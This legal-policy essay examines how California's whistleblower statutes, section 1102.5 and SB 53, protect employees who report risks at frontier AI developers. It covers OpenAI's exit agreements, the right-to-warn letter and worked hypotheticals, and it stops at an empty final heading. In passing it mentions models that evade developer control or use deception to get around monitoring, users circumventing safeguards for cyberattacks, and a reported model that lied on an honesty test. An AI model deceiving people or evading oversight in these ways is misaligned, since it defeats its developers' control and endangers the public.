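# California's Whistleblower and Non-Compete Law as Leverage over AI Developers

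## Background: how a state can reach a company through its employees

Many of the companies that build the most capable AI models are based in California. The state can set conditions on the products they sell or deploy to Californians, and it can set the terms on which they employ people who work in the state. Most debate about AI regulation concerns products, but employment law affects whether a researcher who sees something dangerous can report it without losing their job, and whether one who has lost faith in a company can leave to work for another.

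California's watermark legislation illustrates the sales route. It requires certain providers of generative AI to put digital watermarks in what their systems produce (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). A large provider in Berlin with no employees in California has to follow such a rule if it wants Californian users, but can avoid it by giving them up.

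A state can reach a company through the employees who work in that state, even if the company's customers are elsewhere. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells a government agency that her employer is breaking the law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, forbids the employer from punishing her for the report. To avoid that rule, the company would have to move her job out of California.

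### The employment law involved

Employment in California is at-will by default. If a job has no fixed term, either side may end it on notice to the other, according to *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), as published by Justia. The employer needs no particular reason. Retaliation law makes exceptions to this rule. Retaliation means firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for an act that the law protects. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone will not protect them from most retaliation claims. An employee whose report falls outside the exceptions is still subject to the at-will rule, so it matters a great deal who may report, about what, and to whom.

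Employees also sign contracts that limit what they may say. A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, bars an employee from revealing the company's information. These agreements are common in the technology industry and often still apply after the employee leaves. A non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticising the company and can cover remarks based entirely on public facts.

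A non-compete agreement bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor after leaving. Many states enforce these agreements within limits. California generally does not, so a researcher can quit one San Francisco lab and immediately join its rival. The researcher may not bring trade secrets along, however. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In AI, that might be a training method or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

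Trade secrets complicate whistleblowing too, because a document that reveals a danger may also show a competitor how the system works. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers who favour whistleblower protection, concede in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to competitors.

### Why insiders matter in AI

Anyone can test a chatbot once it is on sale, but hardly anyone outside the company can test a model before its release, read the full results of internal safety tests, or find out that a model did something alarming in an internal trial. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of the information circulating about developers' practices is what the developers chose or had to disclose. They draw on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The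 average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. Hardly any law required companies to publish such information at the time.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had not first obtained approval from the safety board that the two companies shared. A Microsoft spokesperson denied this at the time, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried. The public had no way to check who was right.

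Bullock and Arnold consider a harder, hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors, then discovers in a routine internal evaluation that users who get around the model's safeguards could have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. In its hurry to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal under the law as it stood in mid-2025. Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations of law, so an employee who was fired for taking the test results to a government agency might have had no remedy.

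They also cite financial regulation, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. This is decent evidence that insiders know things regulators miss, even in a field with many inspectors and mandatory filings. It is weaker evidence that legal protection alone would get insiders to report, because the SEC pays for useful tips and California's AI law does not.

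### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Employees' freedom to speak became a public issue in AI in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the standard departure papers, which contained a non-disparagement clause. Departing employees who didn't sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million.

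Departing employees who signed agreed never to criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The secrecy clause largely explains why outsiders had not heard of the practice, which had apparently been running since 2017. Kokotajlo had not signed, and on 11 May he described his decision in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

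OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained documents suggesting otherwise. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former staff from it unless the clause was mutual, according to the CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

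Publicity brought this about without an order from any court or regulator, which somewhat weakens the episode as an argument for legislation. But the publicity depended on one person's willingness to risk most of what he owned, and even he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. OpenAI's promise also did not change the law, so, as Bullock and Arnold point out, any other developer could still propose the same terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and, according to AIWI, began removing them in June 2024.

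On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. Six of them, including all four who were still at OpenAI, withheld their names. The signatories wrote that as long as governments did not effectively oversee AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking concerns to anyone except the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower law covered illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act.

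The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no punishment of critics through their equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may voice such concerns publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

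The last of these goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. In July, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

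### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature was by then considering SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It also contained whistleblower protections for employees of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI labs, according to his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

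Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it cautious support, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo, wrote to the governor in its favour. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they argued that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know". They dismissed warnings that developers would flee the state, partly because the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were. A company that moved its researchers to Texas would still have had to write the safety protocol if it kept selling in California. Their argument doesn't settle whether those researchers would have kept the protection of California employment law.

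Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of his objections concerned whistleblowers. Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and asked a group of academics and policy experts to work out what it should look like.

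That group produced the *California Report* in June 2025, and its discussion of whistleblowing addresses the complaint in the "right to warn" letter. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company may break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, so legislators might consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well as reports of illegality. They leave open whether to protect contractors, because wider coverage increases accountability but costs companies more to administer.

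Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was a "foundation model whistleblower bill" when the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Some commentators who usually resist AI regulation approved of it, which Bullock and Arnold attribute to how little such a rule demands, since a company complies by not punishing whistleblowers. Amendments that summer added duties to publish safety documents and report incidents. The July version's whistleblower protections covered employees and contractors of large developers generally, but the final version gives its added protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

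Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) listed whistleblower protection under "accountability", next to civil penalties. In outline, the statute requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would have caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, so the employee might still have to rely on the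 act's separate ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it is not obvious that the ban would apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta have theirs in Silicon Valley, and xAI has a large engineering staff in the same region. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and partly credited the state's workforce. The number of companies is weak evidence of where their safety researchers work, however, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Companies can also move jobs, as they threaten to do whenever a state proposes to regulate them. California has some influence over AI developers because they want to sell to its large market. How much more does it get from having so many of their researchers work there?

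## What California law protects, and for whom

A researcher at a San Francisco AI company may hold two sets of whistleblower rights. Section 1102.5 lets any employee report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 lets a smaller group, the covered employees of frontier developers, report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The governor's office described the new right as protection for whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks posed by frontier models", but that description is considerably broader than the statute.

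### Section 1102.5: reporting a suspected violation

Section 1102.5 applies to companies of every size in every industry. In the version that FindLaw publishes, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that she has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. A vague suspicion is not enough, but her belief does not have to be correct. Suppose an engineer compares her company's public account of a safety test with the results on the company's server and concludes that the account is unlawfully misleading. If her conclusion was reasonable given what she knew, she keeps her protection even if a court later finds that the account was accurate.

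Reporting a well-founded fear about something legal would not be protected either. An engineer who reported in 2024 that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have struggled to name a law her employer was breaking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, New York's whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, and it protects contractors as well as employees.

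The employee also has to choose the right recipient. Section 1102.5 covers disclosures to government and law enforcement agencies, anyone with authority over the employee, and any other employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. Government agencies include the state Attorney General, the SEC and county health departments. The section also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing. It does not list journalists, campaign groups, outside academics, or colleagues on other teams who have no power to investigate or correct the violation.

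The law protects a report to the right person even if making it is part of the employee's job. Safety staff need this rule more than most because their work includes reporting alarming results. Without it, an employer could argue that they were only doing their job.

The section also bars employers from retaliating against an employee because they believe she is about to report something, because she refused to take part in a violation, because a family member blew the whistle, or because she did so in a previous job. LawAI criticises SB 53 for lacking a similar rule on family members, since spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

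Besides limiting firings, section 1102.5 bars an employer from making, adopting or enforcing a policy that prevents employees from making a report the section protects. A handbook that told staff not to contact a regulator without the legal department's approval would very likely violate this ban whenever an employee reasonably suspected a violation of the law.

Section 1102.5 has a large exception for trade secrets. It does not apply to policies that keep trade secrets confidential, or to action against employees who breach that confidentiality. An employee who tells the Attorney General that her company lied about a test is therefore much safer than one who also attaches the company's code to her report. The section makes the same exception for lawyer-client and doctor-patient confidences.

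### Proving that the report mattered

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for whistleblowing. They point to poor performance or a reorganisation, and the employee usually cannot see the messages in which her managers discussed what to do about her. The rules of proof can therefore decide the case. In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the legislature wrote new ones into section 1102.6 of the Labor Code:

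- The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment.
- The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported anything.

Some courts kept using an older test from *McDonnell Douglas*, a US Supreme Court case on employment discrimination. The test's final step requires the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Kruger (2022), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, ended this practice.

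Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's stores. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended firing Lawson, who had been missing sales targets and getting poor evaluations, and PPG fired him. A federal trial court threw out his whistleblower claim because he could not show that PPG's stated reason, his poor performance, was a pretext.

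Kruger held that under section 1102.6 an employee meets the burden of proof by showing that retaliation contributed to the firing, even if the employer also had a genuine reason. PPG objected that this would send too many weak claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can still end a case early if it has strong enough evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that complaints about the low bar for employees should go to the legislature.

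Suppose an AI company fires a safety evaluator for missing deadlines, two weeks after she complained to the Attorney General. Under the older test, she would have had to show that the deadlines were an excuse. Under section 1102.6, she can concede that she missed them and show only that the complaint also played a part. The company must then produce convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the deadlines alone, perhaps by showing that it had fired others with similar records. This helps employees in the AI industry because managers there can find something to criticise in almost any researcher's work.

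### What a successful employee can recover

An employee who suffers unlawful retaliation can sue for damages, as Kruger notes, and section 1102.5 lets the court order the employer to pay her lawyers' fees. The employer also owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. LawAI reasonably calls that sum meagre, since a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. Damages are the more serious threat, because a researcher who lost equity like Daniel Kokotajlo's through an unlawful firing could claim many times the penalty.

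Section 98.6 is a general ban on punishing employees for using their Labor Code rights. It adds reinstatement, repayment of lost wages and benefits, and its own penalty of up to $10,000. Its text on FindLaw expressly covers conduct under the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so a whistleblower can usually bring claims under both sections. She also has one year from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces these laws, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

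Retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner usually fail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) quotes the bill's author, who cited a state report showing that just over 90% of these complaints were dismissed. The figure covers every industry, and some of the complaints surely lacked merit, but the bill's author attributed most of the dismissals to the difficulty of proving an employer's motive.

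SB 497 was meant to make retaliation easier to prove. Since 1 January 2024, section 98.6 has created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of her protected act. According to the Committee, the employee has to show only that the employer knew of her act and then took action against her. The employer must then present evidence of a legitimate reason, and if it does, the employee has to show that the reason is a pretext. So a company that catches an employee stealing the day after she complains can still fire her.

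Lawyers disagree about where this presumption applies. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) reported that SB 497 had added it to section 1102.5 as well, and the Committee's analysis described section 1102.5 as already having one. Section 1102.5 contains no such presumption. SB 497 changed that section's penalty, which used to go to the state, and the Department of Industrial Relations applies the 90-day rule to section 98.6, not section 1102.5. The mistake may matter little to a whistleblower, because section 98.6 covers reports under section 1102.5, but her lawyer has to remember to plead section 98.6.

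An employee can also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. California's judges created this claim as an exception to at-will employment, for firings that violate a policy already set out in a constitution, statute or regulation. Section 1102.5 is an obvious source of such a policy. Kruger quotes the court's earlier decision in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), which found that the section reflects a "broad public policy interest in encouraging workplace whistle-blowers". Employees tend to add this claim to the statutory ones because it can bring damages for emotional distress and, in bad cases, punitive damages. SB 53 might support a similar claim over catastrophic risks, though a court could well hesitate to allow one for employees whom the legislature chose to leave out of the statute.

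### SB 53: reporting a catastrophic risk

SB 53 created a separate chapter of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds only frontier developers. That month, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is probably well out of date, because training runs keep growing and the count depends on what companies disclose about them. The chapter does not cover a startup that only builds products on another company's model, so its staff must rely on section 1102.5.

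California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for two kinds of report. The first is a report of violations of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part of SB 53 that tells companies what to publish and report. The second, which is new to California law, is a report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, the same standard as in section 1102.5.

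Besides passing the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material. In the incident that causes the harm, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
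- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

These conditions exclude some alarming cases. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, a human is overseeing the conduct, so the attack probably falls outside the definition even if many patients die. That may be a further obstacle for the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, where users get around a model's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks. A model that stole $2 billion on its own would meet the definition, but an employee who warned of the theft would also have to show a danger to public health or safety, and a purely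 financial loss may not qualify.

Covered employees are the people responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, of which the chapter gives four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
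- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Labor Code defines the first kind of incident more broadly than the part of SB 53 that requires companies to report incidents to the state. Under the reporting requirement, stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured, but under the Labor Code property loss is enough, so a security engineer who guards the weights has a good claim to be a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, while a narrow one might cover only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to choose between these readings, and some employees will have to decide whether to report before it rules.

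Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. They may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there, which LawAI finds odd. LawAI notes that an employee can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5. However, a covered employee cannot safely report a danger to that office if the danger breaks no law. It is also uncertain whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

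SB 53 restricts contracts more than the older law does. Section 1102.5 bans rules, regulations and policies that prevent reporting. Section 1107.1 adds contracts to that list, and it also bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully stop a safety researcher from reporting to the Attorney General. But the ban covers only reports to the listed recipients. On its own, it would not stop a company from using a clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers to keep a departing researcher from criticising it in the press.

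Section 1107.1 also has no exception for trade secrets, so on its face it gives a covered employee who sends confidential test data to the Attorney General stronger protection than section 1102.5 does. But section 1107.1 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information and, unlike section 1102.5, does not expressly protect an employee whom the company merely suspects is about to disclose something. If a company fires an employee the day before she calls the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, she may have trouble under either section.

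### Notice, the internal channel and court orders

A frontier developer has to tell covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice in every workplace, give an equivalent notice to new covered employees, and send one periodically to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can give each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. Either way, the company has to form some view of who its covered employees are, which could give a researcher useful evidence. If the company sent her the notice every year, it would struggle to argue credibly in court that she was never covered.

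Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. A chief executive can therefore no longer keep a safety complaint from the board for long, unless it accuses the directors.

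An employee needs only good faith to use this anonymous reporting process, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee can therefore properly report an honest but thinly supported concern, yet have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires her. The chapter does not forbid a company to look for the author of an anonymous report, and on a safety team of a dozen people, the author might be easy to identify.

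In court, section 1107.1 applies the same two-step proof as section 1102.6, and a covered employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could restore her job or block a firing during the case. The judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim. Because damages may take years, the injunction could easily be the most valuable part of the chapter for an employee with a mortgage or a work visa. LawAI notes that employees who sue under section 1102.5 can seek injunctions too.

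Section 1107.1 sets no fine of its own for retaliation. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for, applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or submit required documents, make false statements, fail to report incidents or break their own safety frameworks. LawAI treats the Labor Code's $10,000 penalty as the one that applies to retaliation, but it is uncertain whether that penalty covers retaliation against an employee who reported a danger that broke no law. The penalty in section 1102.5 is for violations of that section, and section 98.6 lists the older whistleblower chapter but not SB 53's new one. The employee would have to rely on section 98.6's ban on retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them", which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, means rights under the Labor Code. SB 53's chapter is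 in the Labor Code, so this is a decent argument, and if it succeeded, the 90-day presumption would apply too. The argument is weaker for reinstatement, because the sentence in section 98.6 that grants reinstatement has its own list of protected acts and omits that phrase.

The Department of Industrial Relations did not include section 1107.1 in its June 2026 list of the retaliation laws that the Labor Commissioner enforces. The section refers to administrative proceedings as well as lawsuits, so the omission may be an oversight. Unless the department adds the section, a covered employee would be wise to plan on going to court.

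Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary of the reports, without names. These summaries should provide the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

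### What is in force after the 2026 session

California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills in 2026 but seems to have left both whistleblower laws unchanged. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* still gave the 2025 wording of SB 53's definitions in June, and FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 matches the bill Newsom signed. SB 497 remains the latest amendment to section 1102.5, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. AB 2027 began in February as an amendment to that section, but BillTrack50 (2026) describes the change as nonsubstantive. Its sponsors then rewrote it to address a different employment matter, and a committee shelved it in May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026).

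The session produced two laws on independent AI audits, including AB 1405, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CalMatters' summary of AB 1405, which predates the final text, says the bill forbids registered AI auditors to prevent their employees from certain kinds of whistleblowing. An earlier committee analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, named the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner as recipients of whistleblower reports. WilmerHale's round-up mentions no change to SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

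### How the two laws fit together

Section 1107.1 leaves section 1102.5 intact and expressly preserves the right of employees it does not cover to report violations of SB 53. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety promises had usually broken no law, so an employee who reported it usually had no whistleblower protection. A large frontier developer now has a legal duty to follow its published safety framework. If any employee, including a recruiter or a chip designer, has reasonable cause to think the company has not done so, section 1102.5 protects a report to a manager or a government agency.

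Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the act's other duties. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must publish certain information when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee may also report a suspected breach of the whistleblower chapter itself, such as a missing internal channel or retaliation against a colleague.

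Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold do not have to publish a safety framework. Their employees can still report false statements and hidden incidents, but they cannot cite the framework requirement to show that a broken safety promise is illegal.

Only covered employees have protection when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law at all.

### One danger, three workers

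Suppose three people at a large frontier developer in San Francisco see the same test results. A model due for release next week can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, in detail that is not publicly available, and the filter meant to block such requests often fails. The company has described the results honestly, and its safety framework permits the release, so it has broken no law. The first is a safety evaluator who runs such tests. The second is an engineer with no safety duties who works on pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The third is a self-employed red-team contractor whom the company pays to attack the model and find its weaknesses.

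| Report to | Safety evaluator | Pre-training engineer | Red-team contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Not protected |
| The Attorney General | Protected | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Not protected |
| A private outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

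The evaluator is a covered employee on any sensible reading, and the test results give her reasonable cause. She can go to her manager or directly to the Attorney General, because neither law requires her to report internally first.

Whether the engineer is protected depends on how she understands the problem. If she tells her manager that the release is dangerous and he fires her for it, she probably has no claim under either statute. If instead she reads the published safety framework, reasonably concludes that it requires a better filter before release, and reports that, section 1102.5 protects her even if she has misread the framework. Her evidence and her worry are the same in both cases, so she would benefit from reading the framework before she speaks to anyone. She could also take the results to the evaluator, who could make the report herself, since section 1107.1 does not require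 first-hand knowledge. But if the company has broken no law, the engineer has no protection for talking to the evaluator.

Both laws protect employees, so they do not cover a self-employed contractor. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. If a staffing agency employs him and supplies him to the developer, section 1102.5 may bind the developer too, because its definition of an employer includes some businesses that get workers for their usual operations from a labour contractor. LawAI's statement that California law leaves out contractors is therefore slightly too broad. If an audit firm employs him, section 1102.5 forbids the firm to punish him for reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and AB 1405 may add further protection if the firm is a registered auditor. These arguments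 mainly help him if he reports a violation of law. None of them clearly protects him if he reports a danger that is lawful, and the developer can still stop hiring his firm.

An employee who tells a private evaluator about the results is not protected, even if the developer has hired that evaluator to test the same model, because a private evaluator is not a government agency and has no authority over the developer's employees. Disclosure can be protected if the evaluator is a public body. A federal testing agency would count as a federal authority for the safety evaluator's report, and the engineer could report a suspected violation to any government agency.

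Neither law protects a disclosure to a newspaper, even if the company has clearly committed a crime or people are in immediate danger. The Labor Code does separately forbid employers from punishing staff for disclosing information about their working conditions. The evaluator could probably tell a reporter that her team works eighty hours a week, but she would risk punishment if she told the reporter about the virus.

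## The case that protected employees make safety commitments enforceable

SB 53 does not help most employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The act's supporters instead emphasize that it makes more of what an AI company does illegal, which gives every employee more violations to report.

A case from before the act shows what its supporters wanted to change. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the newsletter Model Republic. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the risk is arguably greater in models that act on a user's behalf, according to the newsletter. No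 AI law at the time obliged xAI to keep its promise, so an employee who objected had no obvious violation to report.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a large frontier developer did the same thing today. The supporters' argument has four steps:

1. The company must publish a safety framework, so its rule about dishonest models is on record.
2. It must follow the framework, so releasing the model violates California law. If it also claims that the model passed the test, it may be making a materially false statement, which is a separate violation.
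3. Any employee who sees the score and reasonably concludes that the company has broken its rule may report this to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 forbids the company to punish her.
4. The Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

Grok Code Fast 1's score was public, so outsiders could compare it with the rule. If a company kept such a score private, only its staff could make the comparison. The signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter made a similar argument.

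Senator Scott Wiener's case for SB 53 was partly about competition. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models for safety, and Wiener said in a press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". A company that spends weeks on safety tests should not lose customers to a rival that quietly skips them. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis.

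LawAI agrees with the core of the argument. It describes the whistleblower provisions as "an enforcement mechanism" for the transparency rules, and says employees can now correct their company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by going to the authorities. It still calls the provisions a partial success.

Making it illegal to break a safety promise also helps employees who need to hand over documents. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Before SB 53, an engineer who sent the Attorney General internal test results showing a broken safety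 promise could not be sure of qualifying, but now she has a much better claim. The immunity stops the company from suing her over the secret, but does not by itself stop it from firing her.

### Why supporters think it costs little

SB 53 does not require developers to get a licence to train or release a model, and the state does not inspect their offices. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, called whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". A company that keeps its safety commitments pays for little more than paperwork and an internal reporting channel.

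Relying on protected employees also saves the state money. An inspector would need access to unreleased models, time to learn how each company tests them, and a salary that could compete with what the companies pay. A safety researcher at the company already has that access and knowledge. She also sees decisions as they happen, while an inspector might arrive after the model is released.

Some of the saving comes from omitted requirements. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's outside audits, as Mission Local points out. The Assembly's analysis lists several late changes that weakened the bill further. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally. The Office of Emergency Services now gets confidential summaries instead.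 These changes make the law more reliant on insiders, even though it protects fewer of them. With no auditor and no public assessment, employees are very nearly the only independent check on what those summaries contain.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

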